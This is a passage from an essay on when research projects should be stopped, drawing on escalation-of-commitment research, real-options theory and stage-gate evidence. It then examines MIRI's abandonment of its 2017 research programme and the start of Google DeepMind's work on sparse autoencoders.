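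Reputation could explain why the California banks recognized losses after managers left, and perhaps why Guenzel's effect weakened under successors, whose reputations did not depend on the purchase. Guenzel tested this by comparing chief executives of different ages, since younger ones have longer careers ahead and so more reason to care what a board thinks. The effect was no larger among the youngest quarter. Age is a crude measure of concern for reputation and that group was small, so reputation may still play some part.

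A newer defence starts from choices in which neither option is clearly better. Economists usually assume that a rational person either prefers one of two options or finds them exactly equal. In *Choices without preferences*, Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2025) argue that this assumption is unrealistic and that rationality doesn't require it. A safety team may be unable to say whether deeper understanding of AI systems is worth more than tools that people can use sooner. If making the tools slightly better still wouldn't settle the question, the team doesn't value the two options equally either, so its preferences are incomplete.

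A team in that position could harm itself by switching freely. It might move from programme A to programme B because B is no worse, then from B to a slightly poorer version of A because that is no worse than B, and end up with less than it had at the start. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, points out that people can protect themselves by keeping what they have until they get an unambiguous improvement. Sher and colleagues use such conservative policies to explain both attachment to the status quo and the sunk-cost effect.

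IESE's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025), an article from the business school where Müller-Trede teaches, gives examples of persistence. The novelist John le Carré's editor kept buying his work after two books with modest sales, and the third became an international bestseller. Apple's Lisa computer failed commercially in 1983, but its windows and icons went into the Macintosh a year later. These examples are all eventual successes, so they can't show how often persistence succeeds. The article accepts that the Concorde airliner called for a change of direction, but offers no method for telling in advance which projects should continue.

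Incomplete preferences are a better defence for a research team than for a firm selling a business, because a sale price lets the firm compare its options on a common measure. They might explain why a chief executive keeps a business when the comparison is unclear, but not why a market rise that increased the purchase price years earlier should prolong the wait. For that, the chief executive would have to treat the price paid as a stand-in for the value of the business. If sellers insisted on recovering that price, many sales would have been at or near it, but Guenzel found no such clustering. The theory also doesn't help much with bank loans, because recognizing a loss mainly requires estimating what the borrower will repay.

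### Using a departure as a test

The most usable sign from this research is whether the decision changes when the person who made the first choice leaves. For a safety team, the successor is a real case of the newcomer in the earlier question. If the head of programme A leaves and the successor moves most of the staff to programme B within a few months, without new results on either, the earlier wait probably depended more on the person than on the evidence.

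The sign is more reliable when the departure had nothing to do with the programme, as with the retirements in Indian banks. If the board removed the old head because it wanted to move to B, the switch only shows what the board wanted. Outsiders have more reason to suspect that the old head was attached to the programme if the successor cites a result the old head had seen and dismissed than if the successor brings new information. Even then, two careful people with incomplete preferences could settle on different programmes.

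If the successor keeps A, that is some evidence that the wait was reasonable. The evidence is stronger if the successor came from outside, because a deputy who spent years building A may be as attached to it as the old head. Organizational inertia may still slow an outsider down.

An organization can have someone who had no part in the original choice review it, without waiting for anyone to leave. Staff may find ways around such a review. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* mentions a bank that tried to rid its loan officers of sunk-cost bias and met with evasion, although its decisions still seem to have improved overall.

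## R&D projects: does option reasoning discipline managers or excuse them?

A firm that might sell a business can find out what someone would pay for it. Research and development (R&D) managers seldom have such a figure, because nobody knows what an unfinished project is worth. Some therefore treat research as a real option, as distinct from an option on shares. The firm pays a small amount now for the right to pay a larger amount later, and it can abandon the project if the news is bad.

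Option reasoning can justify starting a risky project that fails an ordinary profit calculation. But after bad news arrives, a manager can defend the project by saying that it still has option value.

### Why a project rarely fails for certain

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argued that the comparison between investments and share options often fails. Splitting a large payment into several small ones saves money only if the firm stops before making all of them. So an investment has the value that option theory assigns to it only if the firm will abandon it after bad news.

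Giving up an option to buy shares is easy. The investor can see the market price every day but cannot raise it, and the option expires on a fixed date. If the shares are worth less than the agreed price on that date, the investor lets the option lapse.

An R&D team doesn't have these conveniences, because its own work produces much of the information and may also change what the project is for. Suppose a firm's new aircraft adhesive fails its strength test. The firm has learned that the team could not reach the required strength with that budget by that date, but not that another year would be useless or that furniture makers would not buy the adhesive as it is.

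Adner and Levinthal called this the "impossibility of proving failure" and compared it with Karl Popper's account of science, in which tests can refute a hypothesis but never prove it. For projects the asymmetry is reversed, because one success proves that a project can work but no number of disappointments proves that it can't.

The more freely a team can redefine its goals, the harder it is to say when the firm should stop. If the firm follows each new direction as it turns up, each step depends on the one before, which social scientists call path dependence. This may be a good way to make discoveries. Adner and Levinthal objected only to valuing such work as an option, because the valuation assumes an exit that the firm probably won't use.

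Most projects also have no expiry date unless the firm invents one, and an option with longer to run is worth more on paper. A case at the drug company Merck, which Bowman and Moskowitz re-examined in 2001, shows how much depends on such choices. In the early 1990s Merck's finance staff used the standard formula for share options to value a deal with a small biotechnology company. They treated the early payments as the price of the option and a capital investment about two years later as the price of using it. They took a volatility of 40% to 60% a year from biotechnology shares, and tried lifetimes of two, three and four years, since Merck expected competing products by the end of that period. The calculated value of the option was well above the early payments.

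Suppose the finished project is worth what the later investment would cost, say $100 million, and the interest rate is 4.5%. With 40% volatility and a two-year life, the formula gives an option value of about $26 million. With 60% volatility and a four-year life, it gives about $50 million. Merck had a sensible reason for its time limit, but a manager who wants to keep a project can in good faith add a year to the option's life, which nearly always raises its value.

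Disagreement within the firm adds to the problem. An executive who oversees twenty projects can lose one without much pain. The manager of that one project knows less about the alternatives and may lose a career by stopping. Adner and Levinthal described this as the difference between "holding the option" and "being the option". The dedication that makes the manager likely to succeed also makes quitting hard. Adner and Levinthal were told that staff at one high-technology firm used the name "death row" for projects that kept surviving after the firm had formally agreed to end them.

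### The case for letting goals change

In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, published in the same issue of the journal, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow replied that Adner and Levinthal had defined options far too narrowly. For McGrath and her colleagues, an investment has option value if it creates future choices or gives the firm better access to later opportunities. Stopping is one such choice, but a firm can also enlarge a project, delay it or design it to serve another purpose later. By this definition, an adhesive that might suit either aircraft or furniture has more option value than one that suits only aircraft.

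They also objected to fixing the stopping rule at the start, when the firm knows least. They imagined a firm that sends a boat up an uncharted river to look for gold. The captain has a general heading and a flexible time limit, and chooses a channel whenever the river divides. The gold lies closer to the coast than expected, so the firm uses a railway and a bridge that nobody had planned. A rule that tied the firm to a waterborne route would have kept it from using what the captain learned. But since this captain finds gold, the story can't show how well a flexible time limit works when there is no gold.

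McGrath and colleagues accepted that firms often persist for too long, but blamed poor management rather than the theory. They pointed to other practices that help firms stop, such as stating spending limits publicly, keeping alternative projects available and making failure less threatening. They cited a field study of the baggage system at Denver International Airport, where managers had to recognize the problem, re-examine the plan, look for alternatives and arrange an exit. Comparing the project with earlier expectations was only one part of that process.

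Replying that the theory works when managers apply it with discipline concedes a good deal of Adner and Levinthal's objection, which was about what managers do once they have called a project an option.

McGrath's own example can also be read in two ways. In 2001 she worked with a team in a large organization that planned to offer services in public places over Bluetooth, a short-range wireless technology. The plan required heavy, irreversible spending on the assumption that millions of devices would be in use within three years. The team redesigned it to test as many assumptions as possible with little money, starting in small markets where customers would pay for a solution to an existing problem. The organization later stopped running the venture as a separate business and made it a complement to an existing unit.

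McGrath and colleagues said the redesign made the change easier because the team had sunk less money by then. That is a benefit of spending in stages. Yet the project survived by changing its purpose, which is what worried Adner and Levinthal, and an outsider can't tell from the outcome alone whether the team had discovered a better purpose or was saving face as it abandoned the old one.

In *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004), Zardkoohi concluded that options without constraints can lead to escalation, but mainly outside unregulated, profit-making firms. He also argued that theories of how managers respond to incentives, and of how people explain success and failure, predict the opposite of escalation. Many AI safety teams work in charities, universities or government laboratories, which are outside the area he thought fairly safe.

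### When carrying on after bad news is correct

Some projects deserve more money after a disappointing result. Chulkov's *Rational Escalation* models a manager who can continue a project partly to learn more about it. In simulations, the manager was more likely to continue when the next signal was of higher quality, because such a signal is worth more.

Suppose a bad result leaves a project with a 20% chance of success. Success would be worth 100 units and finishing would cost 30, so finishing now would lose 10 units on average. A further test costs 3 units. If the test is always right, the firm should run it, because it will finish only in the 20% of cases where the project works, for an average gain of 0.2 × 70 − 3 = 11 units. If the test is right only 70% of the time, whether or not the project works, it comes back positive 38% of the time, and most of those positives are false. Averaged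 over all test results, finishing only after a positive one brings in 14 units and costs 11.4. The difference of 2.6 units does not cover the 3 units for the test, so the firm should stop. A manager who wants to continue for the sake of information therefore needs to say how informative the next result will be.

Cost estimates can also mislead a careful firm. *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes* (Adner, 2007) describes rational escalation in the presence of sunk costs. Suppose a project will be worth 100 units and the firm expects to finish it for 80. After spending the 80, the team reports that it needs 50 more. The firm should agree, since it would be paying 50 for something worth 100. If the team then asks for another 50, the same reasoning justifies agreeing again, and the firm ends up paying 180 for a project worth 100. Each decision was right given the figures the firm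 had. If the firm made an error, it was believing the third estimate after the first two had been too low.

The firm was right to ignore what it had already spent, but wrong to ignore the overruns as evidence about its forecasts. A research team that has twice needed an extra year should expect its next request for one year to be too low as well.

### Experiments on option reasoning

Keil (2000), in *Software Project Escalation*, surveyed audit and control professionals and estimated that 30% to 40% of information-systems projects escalate to some degree. The projects that escalated had worse outcomes than the rest, although knowing how a project turned out may have affected auditors' judgments about whether it had escalated.

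Tiwana, Keil and Fichman (2006), in *Information Systems Project Continuation in Escalation Situations*, asked whether some of this persistence might be reasonable. In an experiment with managers in 123 firms, they found that managers recognized and valued options within a project. The managers valued growth options, which are chances to build further work on the project, more than operational options such as changing its scale. Options affected the decision to continue largely through the value managers thought those options added.

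The experiment shows that managers respond to option value, so some of their persistence comes from something other than pride or past spending. It doesn't show that they judge the value correctly. In a real project, the person who estimates the growth options often wants the project to continue.

Those estimates may well run high. According to *Toward a behavioral theory of real options*, noisy signals about an investment lead managers to overestimate its value, and greater uncertainty can even reduce the value of flexibility, contrary to the standard theory. Managers also seem to care least about options that limit losses. *Examining Real Options Exercise Decisions in Information Technology Investments* reports that they value options to grow or delay a project above options to scale or abandon it.

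Managers also handle call and put options differently. A call option is the right to buy something, such as the next stage of a project, while a put option is the right to get rid of something. Guha (2009), in *Two Essays on Escalation of Commitment*, found that managers made worse decisions about using put options than call options, and that a sense of ownership explained the difference. People who feel that a project is theirs are bad at giving it up, even when they have an explicit right to do so.

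Other experiments suggest that option analysis helps people stop projects. Denison argued in 2009 that it makes abandonment come to mind more easily, which *Behavioral Biases in Capital Budgeting* cites as a reason to expect less escalation. Poerink's thesis, *Real Options and bias of commitment escalation* (2013), tested the idea with 64 university students who had a background in finance. Those who evaluated a project by its net present value, the sum of expected future profits and costs in today's money, were more likely to escalate than those who used option analysis. More loss-averse students escalated more. The study was small, and the students' careers did not depend on the project.

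Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) found a similar effect across several studies in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?* People who helped decide to start a project are usually more likely to stick with it when it goes badly. But when the researchers presented the initial information as a real option, participants later saw bad news as more negative and more important, and they escalated less. Boulding and colleagues therefore recommended keeping the original decision maker when the initial information is presented this way.

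These results are compatible if the effect of options depends on when people think about them. Poerink's students and the participants in the 2017 studies considered the possibility of abandoning a project while they were deciding whether to start it, which in effect committed them to watching for bad news. The managers in Tiwana and colleagues' study were judging a project already in trouble, and its options gave them reasons to continue. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments with different participants. It suggests that an organization that first mentions option value after a disappointing result deserves more suspicion than one that included it in the original plan and specified what result would make the option worthless.

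### Stopping rules and expiry dates

Writing stopping criteria in advance, the obvious remedy for open-ended projects, may do little to overcome managers' bias towards continuing. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested this and other decision aids in controlled experiments where senior executives decided whether to withdraw a failing new product. The executives showed a strong bias towards keeping it. Neither better information nor committing at launch to a decision rule they had written themselves greatly reduced the bias.

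Committing to a predetermined rule worked better, as did bringing in a new decision maker to decide whether to stop or continue. Neither removed the bias completely. Rules that people wrote themselves worked less well, possibly because people feel entitled to reinterpret their own rules or choose lenient ones to begin with.

The 1997 experiments suggest that a trigger is weak if the team that set it also decides whether it has occurred. But they involved a product whose sales the executives could see, and research results are usually easier to reinterpret than sales figures. Even a strict rule doesn't solve Adner and Levinthal's adhesive problem, because the team can agree that the adhesive failed for aircraft and ask to start again on furniture.

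To prevent this, Adner and Levinthal recommended fixing the scope as well as the targets of each project team, but not of the whole firm. Senior managers could limit a team to certain markets or technical approaches and give it milestones and strict deadlines. Adner and Levinthal admitted that the firm would then leave some discoveries unused. They compared this tradeoff to the two kinds of error in a statistical test. The team worries most about dropping something that would have worked, but executives also have to worry about projects that tie up people and money that would do more good elsewhere.

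There is less evidence on expiry dates than on stopping rules. Zardkoohi argued that when returns are volatile, the best policy requires flexibility over when to use an option, so a fixed date may force a decision at a bad moment. The death-row projects also show that a formal decision to stop can fail because no one carries it out. Merck's four-year limit had an advantage over an arbitrary deadline because it was based on an expectation about rivals that new evidence could confirm or contradict. But a rival's arrival in one market doesn't close the others, as Adner and Levinthal pointed out, so even with that kind of date the team can still argue for continuing.

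### Budgets in stages

Many firms build stopping points into product development. The best-known version is Stage-Gate, which Robert Cooper introduced in the late 1980s. *Structuring and managing the new product development process* reports that firms all over the world have adopted it. Stage-Gate divides the work into stages, and at the gate between stages, managers decide whether to fund more work.

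Spending in stages seems to go with better results. *Real Options Logic Revisited* compares ways of allocating resources to product innovation and finds that firms that invested in sequence had higher sales from new products. Neither starting with a small commitment nor moving resources between projects had a direct effect. The firms chose their own methods, so better-run firms may simply have been more likely to invest in sequence.

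Some decision gates rarely stop a project. University at Buffalo's *Decision Gate 9* summarizes a survey of 105 business units, which recommended tough decision points where projects "really do get killed". Some businesses that claimed to have gates actually had review meetings, and projects rarely ended after them.

In *Stage-Gate Escalation*, Klingebiel and Esser (2020) studied resource allocation at Sony Ericsson, a former mobile phone maker, and found how this can happen. Early on, uncertainty made it hard to show that a phone's business case was wrong. Better information came later, but by then people were focused on finishing the phone and were less inclined to update the case. When someone did revise a case downward, the project got more attention from the organization, which appeared to make cancellation less likely. Klingebiel and Esser found the same three patterns in data from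 a second company.

The last of these is the most awkward, since gates are supposed to work by drawing managers' attention to bad news. Perhaps attention brings offers of help, or makes cancellation more embarrassing. This was a non-experimental study of two companies, so it can't show how often gates fail elsewhere. Still, it explains how a firm can pass a project through every gate without anyone concluding that the project is good.

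A small first budget can also lead a firm to abandon a viable project because it misses its first gate. *Get fat fast* examines this risk in projects where managers usually underestimate the workload at the start. A research team that gives two people six months to test a hard idea may have set a test the idea can't pass. When the team then returns to its main programme, it will appear to have followed the evidence.

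### Reviewers who did not start the project

The 1997 experiments give better evidence for bringing in someone new than Guenzel's comparison of chief executives, because the experimenters assigned the new decision makers. The 2017 studies limit this remedy, since replacing a decision maker who thought of the project as an option from the beginning may remove someone who would have paid close attention to the bad news.

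Outside review also depends on staff reporting the problems that trigger it. McNamara (2002) studied a bank that responded to deteriorating commercial loans with closer monitoring or a change of decision maker. Loan officers could avoid both by refusing to acknowledge that a borrower's position had worsened. A safety team could similarly avoid review by describing a failed test as preliminary. The organization can make this harder by holding the review on a fixed date, whatever the team reports.

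### What a research organization can copy

A research organization can't simply adopt a stopping rule from product development, because its goals are supposed to change. A team that sets out to build a tool and discovers why such tools fail may have done its most useful work. The rule needs to allow some changes of goal so that the organization doesn't discard such findings, but if it allows every change, the project need never end.

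One way out is to let the agenda change while the projects stay fixed. Each project would have one question, a budget and an end date. When a team finds something more interesting to study, the organization closes the project and the team submits the new idea as a fresh proposal, to compete with the others. The team keeps what it learned, including any tools that make the new work cheaper, but it does not automatically keep the old project's staff and money. This takes some administrative effort, and if approval is slow, the organization will lose momentum on good ideas. A small reserve that researchers can spend without approval would help. Adner and Levinthal described slack of this kind as a long-established way to explore. The size of the reserve limits the total loss, so nobody has to pretend to have calculated an option value for each piece of work.

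The organization can also have someone outside the project set the stopping rule after hearing what the team expects to find. The team could object before work starts but not afterwards. Clear rules are harder to write for research than for business, because a product has sales, whereas two competent researchers may disagree about whether a result counts as progress. They can at least agree beforehand on a result that the approach should produce if it is sound and that a simpler method would not.

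Suitable reviewers may also be scarce. In a small field, people who understand programme A well enough to judge it tend to work on A or on a competing programme, and competitors have their own reasons to want A closed. Two reviewers with opposite leanings, who write down their judgments separately, would be better than one.

Adner and Levinthal also proposed a test: a firm that is really managing options should abandon more projects than other firms do, and abandon them earlier. A research organization can check its own records for this. If it has called its projects options for five years and never abandoned one, the label has probably not affected its decisions. A high rate of closures is less conclusive, because an organization can also close projects out of impatience or underfund them at the first review.

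## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2017 research programme and its end

An organization that is prepared to stop projects should have abandoned some, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has abandoned a large one. MIRI is a nonprofit that began in 2000 and spent most of its history on technical research into how people could build AI smarter than themselves without catastrophe. In 2017 it started an ambitious and largely secret research programme. At the end of 2020 its leaders gave up on the programme as their main effort. They took more than two years to settle on a replacement, and MIRI then turned to policy and public communication.

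### New foundations for AI

MIRI's earlier agenda, agent foundations, was mathematical. Its best-known result was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. By 2017 senior staff thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, might arrive sooner than they had expected, though they still put a medium-to-high probability on its not arriving by 2035. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI announced exploratory research that it would keep private until at least late that year, and promised to reassess it in the autumn.

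By December MIRI had decided to go ahead. It raised about $2.5 million in its year-end fundraiser, more than it had expected to spend in the whole year (MIRI, 2017). It also had a three-year, $3.75 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and planned to expand the research team as soon as it found suitable people.

Nate Soares, then the executive director, explained the research in *2018 Update* (November 2018). Developers train most modern AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers inside a model to improve its outputs. Nobody designs the resulting mechanism, and it is hard to inspect. Soares compared training with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but left them with other goals, as their use of birth control shows. Training might likewise produce an AI whose goals differ from the ones its developers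 intended.

MIRI wanted an alternative to gradient descent that would be as widely applicable but transparent and easy to align from the start. Its researchers wrote software to test their ideas, mostly in the programming language Haskell. They were looking for what Soares called deconfusion, the ability to think about a subject without lapsing into nonsense. He conceded that, for the moment, the case for their progress rested mostly on abstract arguments, with little support from working demonstrations. He also wrote that speed was essential, and that nobody on the team expected the research "to die soon".

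### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

In December 2019, MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight research staff in two years and would soon have a team of 20. Soares wrote that the year's progress had been slower than expected but steady, and that he felt less confused each week. He was disappointed to have spent so much time repairing his own frameworks, and expected more exciting results "reasonably soon". MIRI planned to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

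A year later Soares announced that the project had "largely failed". MIRI (2020) explained that he meant neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others moved to different experiments.

MIRI re-evaluated its strategy during 2021 and 2022, began to pivot in 2023 and announced the new strategy in early 2024. It now seeks an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. MIRI (2024) said it changed strategy because alignment research, both its own and other people's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

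The new work is much more visible. Soares and Yudkowsky published a bestselling book in 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's governance team drafted an international agreement. Going into 2026, MIRI had about seven communications staff, a governance team and a small amount of in-house alignment research (MIRI, 2025). It has since added AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis.

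The table shows spending by the whole institute, so the 2017 programme accounts for only part of it.

| Year | Spending | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.75 million | Mathematical research |
| 2017 | $2.1–2.5 million (planned) | Mathematical research, with the new programme starting |
| 2019 | About $6 million | The new programme |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | The new programme, until it stopped being the main focus |
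| 2022 | $5.4 million | Looking for a new strategy |
| 2024 | $5.6 million (projected) | Building communications and governance teams |
| 2025 | About $7.1 million | Communications and governance |
| 2026 | $8 million (median plan) | Communications and governance |

### Slow progress as a reason to stop

Soares argued that alignment research has a deadline, whereas most late projects are still worth something when they finish. If AGI arrives before anyone knows how to align it, research that would have succeeded five years later is no help. He concluded that a team moving too slowly is "better off giving up" and trying something with a real chance of finishing in time.

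Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years. A programme needs eight years and will certainly work if the team completes it, so it has a 60% chance of finishing before AGI arrives. After a year, the team discovers that it has been working at half the planned speed. The rest will take 15 years and AGI will arrive within 19, so the chance of finishing in time is now 4 in 19, or 21%. A fresh approach would also take eight years and has an even chance of working, which gives it an overall chance of ½ × 11/19, or 29%. The team should switch, even though it is still making progress and has found no evidence against its theory.

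The second of the five checks, the cost of delay, can therefore be measured as the chance of success lost per year. In the example, each year the team puts off the fresh approach lowers its chance of success by 2.6 percentage points, about a tenth of what the approach is worth. Soares's argument has the right form for such an estimate, but he didn't publish the pace MIRI needed or the date it was working to.

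The answer depends heavily on when AGI arrives. If it is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 40 years, the half-speed programme has a 62% chance of finishing in time and the fresh approach has a 40% chance, so the team should stay with the programme. Soares reported significant disagreement about timelines within MIRI in 2018, but the institute later moved towards shorter ones. *The Problem* (2024) reports that MIRI's staff would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

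The pace of basic research is also hard to measure. Soares wrote in 2019 that years often pass between sizeable results. That is true, but it could be used to excuse almost any slow year. A team that accepts both points has to decide in advance how many slow years are too many.

The argument also works only if the team has a better approach to switch to. In the example, the team already knows what its new approach is. If it first has to search for one, and is sure to find it, switching beats continuing at half speed only if the search takes less than three years. MIRI had no replacement approach when it stopped.

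### The year between disappointment and stopping

MIRI's leaders admitted in December 2019 that they were disappointed with the programme, and they ended it in December 2020. In between, they waited for the results that Soares had said he expected. He had not specified a result or a date, so nobody could have held him to a deadline, and at the end of 2020 he could have asked for another year in the same words. Instead, the leaders acted on the failed forecast without a formal trigger, which counts in MIRI's favor.

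MIRI's leaders also planned to increase spending during the wait, from about $6 million in 2019 to $6.8 million in 2020. This was literally an escalation of commitment, but not necessarily a mistake. Soares believed that the new research, unlike the old, would go faster with more mathematicians and engineers. But MIRI had already doubled its research team in two years, and progress was still slower than expected. This was evidence about whether hiring helped, but the leaders said only that they remained optimistic. Spending in 2020 exceeded the plan, largely because MIRI moved staff and took precautions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

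MIRI still had money to change direction after the wait, having received more than $6 million in support in 2020. The wait was harder on the people MIRI had hired for skills that suited this research, some of whom had to find other work.

The strongest evidence against bias is that Soares and Yudkowsky withdrew their main efforts from a programme that grew out of their own ideas and those of their colleague Benya Fallenstein. They did so within four years of starting it. The chief executives Guenzel studied and the California bankers seemed slower to give up on their own choices, and successors often had to do it for them. A newcomer might have stopped MIRI's programme in 2019, but a team that was still hiring had a fair case for continuing one more year.

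MIRI learned that year that the work was too slow, but Soares couldn't say whether the team had carried out the research badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. The cause matters because a better team should retry the research only if the theory is sound. MIRI still knew enough to move its leaders' time elsewhere and let a few people try to save the project, which is roughly what it did.

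Some of the new information came by accident. When the pandemic closed the Berkeley office, many researchers moved into shared houses in quieter areas. They reported that this led to shorter feedback cycles, more experiments on the most important questions, and, as a result, more changes of direction, including the move away from the 2017 programme. If they were right, the team could probably have learned the same thing earlier by changing how it worked.

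### The search for a replacement

The search that followed is harder to defend as a planned wait. In December 2020, MIRI's leaders said they might house a range of research approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or carry forward ideas from the 2017 programme, but they set no date for choosing. All three options were research plans, and the strategy they eventually chose was on a different list.

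The search did not produce it either. In explaining the change, MIRI's leaders pointed to how capable the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had turned out to be, and to how seriously the public and policymakers had begun to take the risk of extinction. People had responded much better than staff expected to Yudkowsky's interviews and an article in *Time* magazine in early 2023. MIRI's leaders had not been waiting for this information, so it can't justify the wait after the fact.

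Keeping an organization free to respond to surprises has some value. MIRI cut its spending by 30% between 2020 and 2022 and did not run a fundraiser while it had no settled plan to offer donors. At the end of 2024 it still had about $16 million, enough for two years. But any organization with reserves can claim this kind of flexibility, and can go on claiming it indefinitely.

MIRI could also have tested the public's interest earlier. In 2018 Soares had decided against outreach because many others were doing it and MIRI was better suited to research. Once the research had failed, MIRI had reason to reconsider, and one writer could have produced a few articles for general readers in a few weeks in 2021. The articles might well have failed, since ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022 and MIRI gives it much of the credit for the change in public mood. Even so, the test would have taken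 little time away from a search that was making no progress.

By Soares's own argument, a year of searching uses up as much of the time before the deadline as a year of slow research. MIRI stopped the programme when it couldn't justify continuing it given the deadline, but nobody at MIRI published a similar limit for the search.

The wait may also have affected MIRI's funding, though it is hard to say how much. Its staff did not know how many donors who had funded alignment research would fund policy work. The 2025 fundraiser, the first in six years, raised just over $1.8 million of its $6 million target and secured all the matching money on offer.

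### Research that outsiders could not check

Much of this assessment relies on what MIRI's leaders said about their own work, because most of it was secret. In 2018 MIRI adopted a policy of keeping results private unless staff explicitly decided to release them.

Soares's case for the policy rested partly on option value. MIRI could publish a finding later but couldn't take it back once others had read it, and an insight about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Waiting would let the staff see where an idea led. Soares added that researchers thought more freely in private, and that it took time to explain half-formed ideas to people who would get little from them. He accepted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit researchers, get feedback and persuade donors. Others would also have less time to build on a result, and might waste effort rediscovering it.

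MIRI had good reasons not to publish, but secrecy also removed the usual ways to tell whether the programme deserved more time. Open Philanthropy had found it difficult to judge the quality of MIRI's research until an outstanding machine learning researcher gave the published work on logical induction a very positive review. For the private research, outsiders could see that spending had more than tripled between 2017 and 2020 and that Soares felt less confused, but not what he had been confused about. When he moved from "steady progress" to "largely failed" in a year, outsiders couldn't tell whether the evidence had changed or only his reading of it.

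Most readers who discussed the policy in the comments on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018) were sympathetic. One, who planned a dissertation on related problems, expected to be frustrated by duplicating MIRI's findings, and another pointed out that newcomers learn the field by reading its rough notes. A third doubted that any replacement for neural networks could be simple, since a system that recognizes cats has to be complicated somewhere. Readers could not tell whether MIRI's private work contained an answer to that objection.

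MIRI already had a partial remedy. In 2017 Soares forecast progress on the public research in five areas, on a scale from 1 to 5, and printed the previous two years' forecasts beside the outcomes. Of those ten forecasts, five were right, three were too high and two were too low. Soares scored the outcomes himself, but his forecasts could still prove wrong. He could have published the same kind of score for the private research, since a 2 or a 4 would not reveal its content. A reviewer sworn to secrecy would have been better still, for the same reason that companies do better when someone outside the project team applies the stopping rule.

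Soares's account of the failure was brief and candid but contained no technical detail, so another group could try the same approach without learning where MIRI had got stuck.

### Pessimism about everyone else

After losing hope in their own programme, MIRI's leaders wrote in 2020 that they remained "quite pessimistic" about most proposals for aligning AI, and that their next projects would probably not resemble the ones popular elsewhere.

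This may have been a considered judgment. The failure of one approach is no evidence that a different one will work, and if MIRI failed because the problem is very hard, other groups' chances look worse too. MIRI had also objected to methods that rely on gradient descent before its own programme failed, and its objection did not depend on that failure. The institute did not ignore those methods, and one of its researchers, Evan Hubinger, published a comparison of 11 such proposals in 2020.

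The less flattering reading is that MIRI was attached to its identity. Its leaders had just learned that they had been too optimistic about a research programme they knew better than anyone, which should have made them less sure of their judgement of research programmes, including those they had dismissed. MIRI had long defined itself by working on basic questions that it thought others were avoiding. Joining another group's agenda would have meant giving up that role, and its specialists in type theory and Haskell would have had less to offer there.

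MIRI then gave up technical research as its main work, which doesn't fit attachment to a particular agenda. It could have been attached to the more general belief that the problem is too hard for current methods, which has survived every change of strategy. But MIRI's leaders think the evidence for that belief has held up too, and people also tend to keep believing things they are right about. To distinguish attachment from sound judgement, MIRI would need to name in advance a result that would make it more hopeful about someone else's approach. Without one, an outsider can reasonably accept that the leaders decided honestly about their own programme and still discount their verdict on others.

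### Whether to leave the Bay Area

By 2020 MIRI's staff had also spent several years weighing whether to leave the San Francisco Bay Area. They were concerned about housing costs, local government, the culture and the chance that conditions there would get much worse. Moving an office is disruptive and they had no obvious deadline, so they could put off the decision indefinitely.

The pandemic then led to an unplanned trial. Researchers who had moved to quieter places found the benefits surprisingly large, and MIRI began to consider relocating permanently. Staff recognized that the evidence had a weakness, since small retreats are often productive partly because they are new and short. Even so, they learned more from a few months of living elsewhere than from years of comparing pros and cons, and they could have arranged such a trial at any time.

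By its own summary, MIRI was "(still)" thinking seriously about a move at the end of 2020. It did not mention the question in its year-end posts for 2024 and 2025. A staff member wrote in 2024 that the institute had moved into a larger office, without saying where.

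## Google DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders

Outsiders had to take MIRI's word for what went wrong with its research, but a team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a similar disappointment in public. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a method for interpreting the numbers inside an AI model. In March 2025 it published tests in which the method did worse than a much simpler one, and made it a lower priority. By the end of that year the team had also dropped the larger goal behind the method. Researchers at other laboratories saw much the same evidence and continued the work.

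### How a sparse autoencoder works

The team works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior by studying its internals. A language model has billions of numbers called parameters, and each of its layers produces more numbers, called activations, as it processes a prompt. Researchers can read all of these numbers but don't know what most of them mean.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, described the problem in a 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours. Researchers first hoped that each number in the activations would stand for one concept, but this turned out to be mostly false. Models often represent a concept as a direction, a pattern across the whole list of numbers. They also represent many more concepts than the list has entries, so the patterns overlap.

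A sparse autoencoder is a simple additional network meant to separate the patterns. It describes each set of activations as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a list of perhaps 100,000, and then rebuilds the activations from that description. Using only a few directions is meant to favor real concepts, because a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge should matter in only a few texts, while a random mixture of concepts would be slightly active everywhere. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so they work out what a direction means by reading the texts that activate it.

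Researchers can define sparsity mathematically, but not readability, so they aim for sparsity and hope that readability follows, which it sometimes doesn't. For example, an autoencoder that has a direction for the word "elephant" can be sparser if it leaves its "starts with E" direction off for that word. The "starts with E" direction then represents words that start with E, except "elephant" and several others.

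### A year of improving scores

In October 2023, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied a sparse autoencoder to a tiny language model and found interpretable directions, including some the researchers had not expected. Another group reported similar results at about the same time, and the method became what Nanda called "a bit of a craze" for most of 2024.

The DeepMind team joined in because the method might make any set of activations readable, which would make much other research easier. Nanda had known that the wider project of fully understanding models would probably fall short, but thought the possible gain justified trying. Releasing a public set of autoencoders for Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, took about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computing power as training GPT-3, which was a lot for this field.

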